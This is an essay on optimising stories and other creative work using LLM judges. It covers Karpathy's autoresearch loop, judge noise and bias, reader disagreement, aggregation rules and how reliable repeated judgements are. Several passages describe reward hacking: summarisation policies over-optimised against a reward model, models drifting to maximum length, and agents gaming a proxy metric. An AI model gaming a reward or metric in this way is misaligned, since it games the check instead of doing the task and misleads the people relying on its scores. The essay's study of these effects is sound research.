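# Optimising creative work when the judgements are subjective and inconsistent

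## What changes when there is no loss function

Optimising creative work means repeatedly changing a story, a pitch, an image or a recipe and keeping the changes that make it better. Software has become good at producing the changes. A language model can write forty openings for a short story in less time than a person needs to read them. But no formula measures the quality of an opening, so a person or a program has to give an opinion. The person or group whose opinion ultimately matters is the *target evaluator*, for instance a magazine's readers or the editor who buys its fiction. Asking them about every draft is slow and expensive, so most opinions during the work come from a stand-in, the *judge*. Today the judge is usually a language model instructed to grade or compare drafts.

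Much of machine learning grew up on problems that need no judge, because a loss function does the job. A loss function is a formula that turns the gap between what a model produced and what it should have produced into a single number, where lower is better. Google's *Linear regression*, a teaching page, uses a model that predicts a car's fuel economy from its weight. For a 2,370-pound car the model predicts 23.1 miles per gallon, the car really gets 24, and the squared loss is (24 − 23.1)² = 0.81. Over N cars one takes the average:

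mean squared error = (1/N) × Σ (actual value − predicted value)²

If a change to the model lowers this average, its predictions for those cars have moved closer to the truth, and nobody's opinion affects the result. The formula stays the same between attempts, the same predictions always give the same result, and a computer can calculate it thousands of times a day at almost no cost.

### Karpathy's loop

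In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, published *autoresearch*, a small program that shows how much an unattended search can do with such a number (Karpathy, 2026). It gives an AI coding agent the job of improving how a small language model trains. The agent may change anything in the file that holds the model and its training procedure, but it may not touch the file that prepares the data and measures the result. A human writes the agent's instructions in plain English in a third file. The agent edits the training code, trains the model for five minutes, and reads the validation loss, which is the loss on text the model did not train on. It keeps the edit if the loss fell and discards it otherwise, then tries another. That makes about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred overnight.

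The loss is bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of the validation text. The better the model predicts the text, the fewer bits it needs. Karpathy chose this unit because it does not depend on vocabulary size, so the agent can change the architecture and still compare the result fairly with the previous one.

Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reported that the loop's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a single agent and a team of cooperating agents started from the same kind of code at 0.998 bits per byte. The single agent needed 65 experiments to reach about 0.978, and the team needed 34. The loop can also find no improvements, which is just as useful. When the single agent started from a version the team had already tuned,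 it ran 100 experiments and kept none.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this success to a signal that is "scalar and unambiguous". That is nearly right, but the loss varies with the random starting point. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, repeated a training run on different machines more than a month apart and got two models identical to the last bit. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) measured the variation between starting points on a Mac mini, a far slower machine than the one Karpathy used, and found a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte, more than the whole gain from 0.998 to 0.978. It also cites an independent study, with 693 runs of unchanged code on a related benchmark, which estimated that a check based on one run would accept about one in seven useless changes as improvements. The loss can therefore mislead about any single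 edit, but averaging several training runs corrects for this, and nobody disputes what the average measures.

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task easy to train an AI on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Karpathy's task falls a little short on speed, since each check takes five minutes, but does well on the rest. Karpathy's own list, quoted by Willison (2025), requires only that one can start again, make many attempts, and reward each attempt automatically.

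### The same loop with an opinion in it

Karpathy has also written, in a post that Kahn quotes, that "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate" can go into such a loop. A language model's opinion of a story opening is quick and cheap to get, so it seems to qualify. Suppose the agent edits an opening instead of the training code, asks a judge "is this opening better than the last one?", and keeps the edit whenever the answer is yes. People already build systems like this. SourcePulse's *autonovel by NousResearch* describes one that writes whole novels by the modify-and-keep method, with a mechanical cliché detector and a language model judge in place of the loss.

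The software still works without a loss function. The loop runs all night and by morning has logged many improvements, some of which may be real.

First, the judge's answer can change each time it is asked. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had language models judge the same answers three times on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. The most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. This is *noise*, variation in judgements that averages out over enough independent repeats. In a keep-or-discard loop, a judge that must name a winner and has no lean either way will approve about 50 of every 100 edits that make no difference. When the *AutoScientists* agent's edits brought no improvement, the validation loss let it finish without keeping any.

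*Bias* is a judge's error that stays the same however often one asks. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs of written responses, showing each pair in both orders so that neither position should have won more often. The model still tended to score the first text higher, in around 60% of cases. Judges also differ in how harshly they grade. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays and found that models whose rankings agreed about equally well with those of human graders could still differ in harshness by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Averaging repeated grades from one model made its score stable but no more accurate. Harshness does little damage in a loop that only compares drafts under a single judge, because it lowers both scores alike. A preference for long or ornate writing is worse, because it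 favours one draft over the other.

There may also be no single right answer. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) used ratings of 1,471 stories by 101 readers to model each reader's taste separately, based on 17 measurable features of the text. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, preferred readability and rich language; the other, mostly experts, cared more about how themes develop, rhetorical variety and how feeling changes through the story. The split is approximate because many readers had rated only a few texts. But it means that an edit can improve a story for one group and make it worse for the other, and asking more often will not settle whether the edit is an improvement. Treating this *disagreement* as noise discards information about what people want.

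A small formula keeps the three apart. Write the judge's score for a text as

score = v + b + ε

where v is what the text is worth to a particular reader, b is the judge's bias on that text, and ε is noise. Averaging k independent askings divides the standard deviation of the noise by √k and leaves b where it was. Suppose a plain opening is worth 7.0 out of 10 to the target reader and an ornate one 6.8, but the judge overrates ornate prose by half a point. Its average scores will be 7.0 and 7.3. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, a single asking for each opening picks the wrong one about 58% of the time. With a hundred askings for each, the judge picks the wrong one about 98% of the time. The repeats did exactly what they should, and made the judge reliable about its own preference. Now take another reader, who loves ornate prose and would give that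 opening an 8. For this reader the judge was right all along.

Raw agreement figures do not show whether judges disagree because of noise, bias or different standards of quality. For example, in *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), five judge models scored 950 responses to creative prompts for quality, from 1 to 5. All five gave the same score to only 6.8% of the responses, and they came within one point of each other on 53.3%.

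Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* describes a case where the loop went wrong. Prolific, a company that recruits people for studies, let an agent tune the training of a small chat model. Instead of a plain loss, the agent used a preference metric, which was the share of answer pairs on which the model favoured the answer that GPT-4 had preferred as judge. An untrained model scores 0.500 by construction. At experiment 18 the agent scored 0.508 and kept the change, but it could not reproduce the result. After 50 experiments it settled on a recipe that scored 0.492. Prolific then collected 1,507 blind comparisons from 305 people, who chose the model trained with that recipe over the untrained model 52.1% of the time, which is within chance.

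A researcher then spent five minutes asking the same agent to take stock and propose something new, and it proposed two better recipes. They scored 0.628 and 0.648 on the metric. People preferred them to the untrained model in 66.4% and 59.7% of comparisons respectively, so the recipe with the lower score did better, though the two were level when people compared them directly. The metric's ranking of the four trained recipes matched people's except that the top two were swapped. This was one run on one small model, but it is plausible that a proxy can be good enough to find the right region and still too coarse to pick the best recipe in it.

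### Vocabulary and some history

The *reward* is the number that an optimisation procedure is designed to increase, and it can be a loss with its sign reversed. A reward that comes from a check with a definite answer, such as a unit test for code or a word count for a story, is called a *verifiable reward*. For a maths problem, it can be as simple as +1 for the right answer and −1 for anything else. Jia and colleagues describe a spectrum with mathematics and coding at the verifiable end and creative writing at the other.

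A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that one optimises in place of the thing one wants. Validation loss is already a proxy for a language model's usefulness, and *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that people who scaled up Karpathy's loop saw the gaming of that metric as its main weakness. The gap between proxy and goal is wider for writing. Researchers used to score machine-written summaries by ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, called such measures "rough proxies" for quality and instead asked people to choose the better of two summaries, which is called a *pairwise comparison*. They used these choices to train a *reward model*, which predicts which output people would prefer and can then score new summaries without asking anyone.

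Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train on such a score. The model in training, called the *policy*, produces an output and receives a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make outputs with high rewards more likely. This suits writing, which has no correct answers, because the procedure doesn't need any. Without them, though, the policy learns whatever the reward happens to favour.

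In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained software agents from people's choices between pairs of short video clips of the agents' behaviour. By 2020 OpenAI had applied the method to text at some scale. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company's post on that project, describes about 80 contractors comparing summaries of Reddit posts. A model of 1.3 billion parameters trained on their choices beat one of 12 billion trained only to imitate human summaries. From 2023 language models took over much of the judging. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, published that year by Zheng and colleagues, examined the practice and catalogued its biases, including a bias towards long answers. Using models as judges made opinions nearly as easy to obtain as a computed loss, but those opinions no longer came from the audience.

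### Choosing, revising, training

The same feedback can do three jobs, which place very different demands on the judge. The least demanding is choosing among drafts, as when a model writes eight openings and the judge picks one. Even if the judge picks badly, the result is an opening the model would have written anyway.

In revision, the judge's verdicts or criticisms shape the next draft, which then goes back to the judge. *Autoreason* (SHL0MS, 2026) extends Karpathy's loop to subjective work in this way. Errors can accumulate over repeated passes. A judge that favours ornament accepts a little more of it each time, and after ten passes the opening may be unlike anything the model would have written unprompted.

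Training on a judge's verdicts changes the model itself, so the judge's preferences turn up in everything it writes afterwards. Training also uses more verdicts. OpenAI trained its summariser on a million episodes, each with its own reward. The contractors who judged the summaries tended to prefer longer ones, and the models drifted to the longest length allowed. When the researchers controlled for length, the larger model's win rate against human-written summaries fell from 70% to 65%.

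*Optimisation pressure* is how hard a procedure searches for whatever raises the reward. It generally increases from choosing to revising to training, and a small flaw in the judge matters more at each step. OpenAI tested the effect of this pressure by training summarisation policies to different strengths against the same reward model and asking people to rate the summaries. Beyond a certain point, more optimisation made the summaries worse. This was an early case of what is now called *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure. A judge good enough to pick one draft out of eight may therefore be a poor one to train on.

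Without a loss function, most of the work comes before the optimisation loop can start. The first step is to decide whose judgement counts, because until then nobody can tell a disagreement from an error. The next is to measure how consistent that judgement is. After that, one chooses between scores, comparisons and rankings, and builds a judge from a written list of criteria or from people's past choices. One can then use the judge to select drafts, to revise them by critique and, if it has proved reliable, to train a model. All three uses need checks that the judge is not being gamed. The last step is to show the result to people who took no part in producing it.

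## Deciding whose judgement counts

Before anyone generates a draft, it helps to write a one-page specification that records who the work is for, what it must contain and how to settle differences of opinion. The specification partly serves the purpose of the loss function in Karpathy's loop, where the agent could not change the file that measured its results. Without a specification, the standard shifts between rounds. For example, if the client dislikes a draft but a colleague loves it, the next draft may be written to please the colleague.

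### Writing the specification

The first step is to specify the target evaluator, and "general readers" is too vague. A single client is the easiest case, because one can ask them directly. A readership needs a description precise enough to recruit from, such as "subscribers who finished at least one story last year". With a panel of experts, one has to decide whether they are the audience or are guessing what the audience would think. A fiction editor may love a story and still turn it down because the subscribers would hate it, so the specification should include the question the evaluator will answer, such as "would you buy this?", as well as who the evaluator is.

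The next step is to collect examples of work the target evaluator likes and dislikes, as similar to each other as possible. Comparing ten openings from admired novels with ten from a slush pile mostly shows how published writing differs from unpublished writing. If the evaluator is an editor, two openings for the same story, one she kept and one she cut, reveal much more about her taste. Some of these pairs are worth setting aside to test the judge on later.

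The next step is to separate the checkable requirements from the subjective judgement. Suppose the opening must be 150 to 250 words long, use the first person, mention the lighthouse and give the year as 1953. A program can count the words and search for the year, and a language model can answer yes or no about the rest. A draft that fails any check goes back before the judge sees it. Otherwise the judge may choose a 400-word opening because it had more room to be charming.

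*Beyond Correctness* (2025) applied this separation to a test set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the candidate texts for bad grammar, factual inconsistency or ignoring the prompt, and a later check removed pairs that differed greatly in length. Trained annotators' ratings of creative quality determined which text in each remaining pair was preferred. Reward models that reach 95% accuracy on a benchmark full of obvious errors scored 52.7% on these pairs, so a judge that seems to recognise creative quality may only be good at spotting errors.

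A word limit belongs among the checks if the editor would reject a draft that broke it. Average sentence length is just as easy for a program to measure, but it doesn't belong there because it is only a proxy for something she might like. Even correctness can be a weak guide to what people choose. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which answers people had accepted on a mathematics forum. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen accepted answer above a randomly chosen rejected one, where 0.5 is a coin toss. Programs that checked correctness reached 0.55 at best, while written criteria such as "every inference warranted, no jumps" reached about 0.65.

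### Noise or disagreement

Suppose one reader gives an opening an 8 and another gives it a 3. If they rescore it two weeks later as a 5 and a 6, the gap was mostly noise. If they give it an 8 and a 3 again, they disagree, and the gap is not measurement error. Anyone who averages their scores is then deciding for them how much each reader's judgement counts.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) attributes noise to lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and mistakes by the people running the study. It counts disagreement as signal when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Repeating the question does not fix noise caused by unclear guidelines. Two readers who understand "engaging" differently will disagree every time, and will seem to have different tastes. Asking each of them what they took the word to mean takes little time and can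 save a lot of theorising.

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes a good design for telling the two apart. Three annotators had rated texts by how subjective they were. The researchers selected the texts on which one annotator's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two, and added 30 on which the three had agreed more closely. They invited the same annotators to rate all 250 again, without telling them that they had disagreed on most of these texts. Two of the three did so, and the researchers then briefly interviewed them about what had influenced their scores. The 30 added texts give a baseline for how far scores move when there was little disagreement initially.

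When annotators can't be asked to judge the same work twice, their group membership can help separate differences in taste from noise. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that preserves differences between groups while reducing noise from individual annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) infers the groups from the ratings by clustering annotators who tend to agree. With either method, a reader with consistent but unusual tastes is likely to look careless, so asking twice is better where practical.

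### Three drafts and a hundred readers

Even if readers are perfectly consistent, someone still has to decide whose judgement counts. Suppose a hundred readers each rate three drafts of an opening out of 10, and would all give the same ratings again tomorrow.

| Draft | 60 readers | 40 readers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare | 8 | 3 | 6.0 |
| Ornate | 3 | 8 | 5.0 |
| Middling | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

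The middling draft has the highest mean score, although it is nobody's favourite. The spare draft wins every majority vote, beating each of the others by 60 to 40. Switching from the spare draft to the middling one lowers sixty readers' scores by 1.5 points each and raises forty readers' scores by 3.5 points each. The mean rises, but treating that as an improvement assumes that one reader's gain can make up for another's loss. A majority vote doesn't measure how much anyone cares.

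The right rule depends on how the draft will be used. If every subscriber gets the same issue and the magazine mainly wants to avoid cancellations, the middling draft is a sensible choice, since nobody rates it below 6.5. If people buy a story only when they would give it at least a 7, the spare draft sells sixty copies, the ornate one forty and the middling one none. A magazine that can send different openings to different subscribers should drop the middling draft and send each subscriber whichever of the other two they rate an 8.

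The result also depends on the mix of readers. If a share p of them prefers the spare draft, its mean score is 3 + 5p, which exceeds 6.5 only when p is above 0.7, but it wins a majority vote whenever p is above 0.5. Between those values, the ornate draft wins on the mean and the spare draft wins the vote. Small panels add sampling error. Five readers drawn at random from this hundred would have a majority for the ornate draft almost a third of the time.

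So the aggregation rule is part of the specification, and someone should write it down before seeing any scores. "Choose the draft that most subscribers prefer" selects the spare one. Adding "but discard anything that more than a quarter of them rate below 4" selects the middling one instead, because the other two fail that condition. In a loop that revises drafts hundreds of times, the rule also shapes the drafts themselves, and a loop that maximises this mean is likely to keep producing middling ones.

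Datasets also contain such rules, often without much notice. *Beyond Correctness* kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text. Under this majority vote, a third annotator who firmly preferred the other text has no influence on the result. Jury learning, a method that *Beyond Majority Voting* mentions, instead selects a juror from each representative group. Somebody still has to allocate the jury seats, but they do it openly.

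### How far groups of readers differ

Real splits can be as sharp as the invented one in the example. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing produce excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers then chose the better written excerpt from unlabelled pairs of one human and one AI text. When the models worked from a prompt alone, MFA-trained readers favoured the human writing, while general readers favoured the AI writing. The 28 MFA-trained readers had an odds ratio of 0.13 for choosing the AI text, or about 26% of choices. For the 516 general readers, who were college-educated, the ratio was 1.82, or about 57%.

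The MFA readers had also written the human excerpts. None judged their own, but they may have favoured the kind of writing they were trained to produce.

The MFA readers also agreed with one another more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the MFA readers reached 0.41 on writing quality and the general readers 0.08. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low figure to diverse tastes. That is plausible, but careless clicking would also produce a low figure, and only asking the same readers again would distinguish the two. Either way, "college-educated readers" is a poor target evaluator, because their average preference describes few of them well.

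Marco and colleagues found even larger gaps between datasets. Business students preferred the AI text in 57.6% of cases, and critics and professional writers preferred it in 2.2%. But the two groups judged different texts. The students compared a small model's writing with that of average writers, while the critics compared larger models' writing with stories from *The New Yorker*. Chakrabarty and colleagues' result is stronger evidence about differences between readers because their two groups judged the same pairs.

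Cultural differences in judgement are real but sometimes smaller than one might expect. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), people in 14 language groups read story summaries and chose between two morals. The morals varied in whether they belonged to that story and whether their author shared the reader's culture. In more than 2,100 choices, culture had some influence, but whether the moral suited the story mattered more. The language people judge in can also matter. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) had two annotators per country rate generated stories. Their scores correlated at 0.7 to 0.9 for stories in Indonesian, depending on the criterion, but as low as 0.2 for stories in English. The paper suggests that one annotator may like concise English and the other a fuller style. Two people per country is very few, but it would be prudent to have readers judge in the language they will read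 in.

### Do editors agree on slop?

*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) tested whether professionals agree on what counts as "slop", the popular word for formulaic, low-quality machine prose. The researchers asked 19 specialists in writing, language technology and related fields to define the word, and condensed the answers into seven kinds of fault: low density of information, irrelevance, factual error, bias, poor structure, incoherence and the wrong tone. Three copy-editors with 15 to 30 years' experience then read news articles and short answers to search queries. They first said whether each text was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers, so that the researchers could compare their judgements.

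The editors hardly agreed on whether a text was slop overall. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. Kappa can understate agreement when one answer is uncommon, and the editors called only about a third of the texts slop. A measure less sensitive to this gave 0.07 to 0.21, which is still poor.

The editors agreed far more on which passages had problems. Between 64% and 80% of the text one editor highlighted in the articles overlapped with another's highlights. These figures aren't corrected for chance, and one editor marked more than three times as many passages per article as another, so some overlap was inevitable. Agreement on whether a text contained a particular fault was good for factual errors and bias, but weak for tone and structure.

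The editors also gave the faults different weight. For one, low density, irrelevance, factual errors and bias all predicted a verdict of slop. For another, only low density did, and for the third, no single fault was a reliable predictor. So "avoid slop" is a bad instruction in a specification, even for a panel of experienced editors. "Cut sentences that add no information" is better, because it names a fault they can find and depends less on how each editor weighs the faults. Shaib and colleagues also gave GPT-5 the editors' guide, and its agreement with the human verdicts was 0.01. This is weak evidence against the model, because the editors agreed no better with one another.

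### Can anyone specify taste?

Some critics, such as the designer and writer Celine Nguyen, would object to this whole exercise. In *Why We Like Things* (Asterisk, August 2026), Nguyen rejects the idea, popular in Silicon Valley, that taste is a measurable asset that some people have more of, though she does not think taste is innate or mystical. She describes learning design by collecting thousands of images and then getting feedback, and admits that this sounds just like training a model. But she doubts that more data would be enough, writing that "scale seems less important than selectivity". People draw on inputs that look irrelevant, such as the 1990s Belgian fashion she studied while designing software, and on private history, such as the former girlfriend whose baking led her to order cardamom pastries.

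Nguyen also takes from Kant, by way of Hannah Arendt, the idea that a judgement of taste is an attempt to persuade. One can only "woo the consent of everyone else", and people refine their preferences by explaining them to others. Good taste also keeps changing, because a style that everybody accepts soon provokes a backlash. If she is right, a specification records taste at one point in a continuing conversation and will go out of date.

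In *LLMs don't have Taste Buds* (November 2026), the generative artist Ahmad Moussa says he chooses things by the joy they give him, and that having to justify every step would stop him making anything. AI agents need a goal and instructions at the start, whereas he follows a desire to see what could be. "How can I encode something that I can't really put into words?" he asks. Moussa has found some ways of working with agents that suit him, but he thinks work built to satisfy a checklist comes out generic and hollow. In *But where does taste come from?* (2026), the programmer Christine Lemmer-Webber argues that people develop taste by practising a craft and failing at it, which those who leave the making to a model never do.

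*Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*, an overview on the website Gwern.net, suggests that taste may come down to "relatively few parameters" learned from experience. Its author has a model read a person's writing and extract a manual of style, and collects "anti-examples", which are edits that the model proposes and the writer then reverses. In *"Taste" Will Not Save You* (2026), Philip Su expects people to lose faith in taste as they did in prompt engineering, which many took for a lasting profession until models stopped needing careful prompts. Su argues from that one failed forecast, though, and does not show that a model has learned anybody's taste.

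People arguing about taste often conflate the claim that nobody can write it down with the claim that nobody can learn it from examples. Moussa's complaint is about writing it down, and the evidence partly supports him. Spangher and colleagues collected 96,000 stories and 5.7 million votes from a Reddit writing forum. They built one model on written criteria and program checks, and another that also learned directly from the stories and votes. The first model reached an AUC of 0.665, and going from 8 criteria to 144 had added only about 0.06. The fuller model reached 0.79. Above the chance level of 0.5, the criteria captured 57% of what the fuller model could predict. Some of the remainder came from features unrelated to quality, but after allowing for these the researchers still put the unwritten part at 34% or more. They don't call it tacit knowledge, because they have only ruled out other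 explanations.

The gap between the written criteria and the fuller model depended on who was judging. For best-of lists chosen by experts, the criteria did as well as the model. Across all the fields in the study, crowd votes were the hardest preferences to put into words, and the gap tended to grow with the number of judges. This is a reason to choose an editor over a crowd as the target evaluator, if the project allows it.

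In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, the first prompts included 20 sample excerpts and a written description of the author's style, but the MFA readers still preferred the human versions. After the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works, the same readers chose the AI text about 58% of the time, and general readers 70%. So the model learned something from the books that it had not learned from the description. How much an author had written made almost no difference, which fits Nguyen's remark about selectivity. But imitating an established author for 450 words is easier than knowing what that author would want to write next.

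A better test would follow one editor. It would record a few hundred of her decisions to keep or cut, train a model on a growing share of them, and measure how well the model predicts the rest. She would repeat some decisions blind, to show how much of her behaviour is predictable. If the model's accuracy approaches that limit as examples are added, the examples capture her taste, whether or not she can describe it. If accuracy levels off well below the limit, more examples of the same kind will not help. Testing the model on her choices a year later would show whether her taste had changed, as Nguyen would expect. The fairest way to test Moussa's worry is to have the editor choose, without labels, between new work made from her written brief, new work selected by the trained model, and new work by a colleague who knows her well.

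## Measuring how much the same judgement changes

Once the specification names an editor as the target evaluator, the next step is to measure how often she contradicts herself and how often the language model that will stand in for her contradicts itself. These rates determine how many times to ask each of them before acting on a verdict.

### Running the test

A reasonable test starts with about 40 pairs of drafts that resemble the choices the judge will face later, such as two competent openings for the same story. Pairing good drafts with hopeless ones would make any judge look consistent. The judge picks the better draft in each pair, then later picks again without seeing its first answer. If the judge is a model, every call starts a new conversation. An editor needs a gap of a week or two, with the repeats mixed among unfamiliar drafts, because if she recognises a pair she may repeat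 her first answer from memory.

Anything that will vary during the real work should also vary in the test. Zhu (2026) points out in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that repeating a single prompt measures only the randomness in how the model produces its answer, not how much the verdict depends on the wording. One workable plan is to have the model judge every pair on three separate days, in both orders and under two wordings of the instruction, twice per combination each day, for a total of 960 short calls. Because each day includes the same combinations, differences between days can't come from the wording. The log should record each verdict with the exact model version, the settings and the full prompt.

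*Test-retest agreement* is how often the same judge gives the same verdict on the same item when asked again. With more than two calls per item, it is the average agreement over all pairs of calls. A judge that picks the spare opening in three of four calls agrees with itself in three of the six possible pairs, or 50%. Agreement between judges is measured the same way, except that each pair has one call from each judge. If a judge repeats its verdict on 80% of forty items, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 92%.

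Raw agreement also includes matches that would happen by luck. On MT-Bench, the set of open-ended questions that *Rating Roulette* used, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that a judge agreeing with people 85% of the time had a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.48. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction, and also copes with more than two judges, missing answers and numerical scores:

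α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is the average disagreement between pairs of judgements of the same item. The expected disagreement is the average between pairs drawn at random from all the judgements of all the items. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, follows the convention that an alpha above 0.67 is acceptable and one above 0.80 is good.

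If an editor marks 100 drafts "keep" or "cut" and repeats the exercise a fortnight later, she might give the same verdict on 80 of them. If she keeps half the drafts each time, two verdicts drawn at random would differ 50% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.60. If she keeps only one draft in ten, random verdicts would differ just 18% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.18 = −0.11, and her 80% agreement is slightly worse than chance. This matters once a loop has been running for a while, because the judge then rejects most new drafts and raw agreement would be high even by chance.

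For scores from 1 to 10, the usual measure of disagreement is the squared difference between the two scores, rather than whether they match. A 7 followed by an 8 adds 1 to the disagreement, while a 3 followed by an 8 adds 25.

### Why people change their verdicts

*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) tested how consistently expert judges scored the same wine. Panels of four judges tasted a flight of 30 wines that included three samples poured from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year from 2005 to 2008. Only about 10% of them kept their scores for the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from Bronze to Gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked, which suggests that people may be better at rejecting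 bad drafts than at choosing among good ones.

The identical samples were in the same flight, so a change of mood from one day to the next can't explain the result. The order of the wines or a tired palate could explain it, but Hodgson's design does not separate the two effects. Order and fatigue probably affect readers too. An opening looks better after three dull ones, and an editor may be skimming by the thirtieth. Mood matters more when the same piece is judged again days later.

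In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%, compared with about 36% expected if both had accepted papers at random. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports similar results from a larger experiment at the 2021 conference, where the committees disagreed on 23% of papers and about half of the accepted list would have changed. It also suggests that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary, so picking one draft out of fifty may be more arbitrary than picking several.

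These experiments compared committees with each other, so they don't show how often a reviewer would change her own mind. Cortes and Lawrence split the variance of about 6,000 individual review scores into three parts. The part shared by a paper's reviewers was 1.28, differences in how generously reviewers used the scale added 0.24, and each reviewer's own view of the particular paper added 1.27. They call the last part subjective opinion, but each reviewer scored a paper only once, so it must also include any variation in how the same reviewer would score that paper from day to day.

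Hurry may also affect judgements. Reviews that arrived after the 2014 deadline tended to be shorter and less confident, and gave higher scores. Fatigue could explain this, or late reviewers could be more generous people.

### Why a model changes its verdict

A language model writes its verdict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The *temperature* setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a judge choosing between two drafts would pick the first with a probability of 60% at temperature 1. At 0.5 the probability rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, and at zero the judge picks the first draft every time. Lowering the temperature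 therefore makes the verdicts more consistent even when the judge only slightly favours one draft.

*Rating Roulette* found that switching off the random draw lowered three models' agreement with people by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points when they judged whether a summary was true to its source. *Rating Roulette* treats this as a drawback, but the drop was no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run.

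A judge's verdicts can change even at temperature zero. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers repeatedly. Lowering the temperature from 1 to zero cut the share of verdicts that went against a model's own majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. One question still split 50–50. Dalerci and colleagues also fixed the random seed, and their judge's scores still changed. The likely cause is that the provider's servers process many customers' requests together. The grouping can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference is enough to change which one the model picks, and the rest of the judge's reasoning then follows from a different word.

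Earlier messages in the conversation are another cause, because they are part of the model's input. A judge that has just read six lush openings and given each a 7 may score the seventh differently than if it had seen that opening alone.

The wording of the judging instruction also has an effect. Yagubyan tried two versions on ten questions with both models, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. One version also told the judge to work step by step, so the two differed in more than phrasing, although Yagubyan calls them equivalent. Some of the changes may also have been due to chance, since each majority came from only 20 calls.

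Finally, the provider may replace the model. Norman and colleagues note that companies update the models behind their services, sometimes without announcing it. They ran all their tests within five weeks and did not measure the effect of these updates. In a project lasting several months, the judge used in June may not be the model tested in March, even if the name is the same.

### Why the published figures differ

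The 61.3% that *Rating Roulette* reported for its steadiest judge looks low beside two later results. Yagubyan reports 86% consistency within a judge, and Norman and colleagues found an average test-retest reliability of 0.943 across 16 models on MT-Bench. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what each study counted and how it ran the model.

| Study | Judge | Temperature | What counts as agreement | Result |
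|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rating Roulette* | Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 0.6 | Same verdict in all three runs | 61.3% |
| Yagubyan | Two small OpenAI models | 1.0 | A call matches that judge's own majority | 86% |
| Yagubyan | The same two, compared | 1.0 | Both judges have the same majority | 76% |
| Norman and colleagues | 16 models | 0 | Verdicts match when repeated | 0.943 |

Three verdicts are much less likely to all agree than one verdict is to match the majority. If every call had an 86.4% chance of matching the majority, three calls would all agree only about 65% of the time (0.864³ + 0.136³). So the judges in the first two rows may be about equally noisy. The 76% in the third row is the agreement between majorities over 50 calls, and single calls to the two models would probably have agreed less often.

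Temperature explains some of the rest. Norman and colleagues ran a smaller Qwen 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, at a temperature of zero and found a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench. *Rating Roulette* ran the larger one at 0.6 and got an alpha of 0.563. The models and samples also differed, so temperature can't explain the whole gap.

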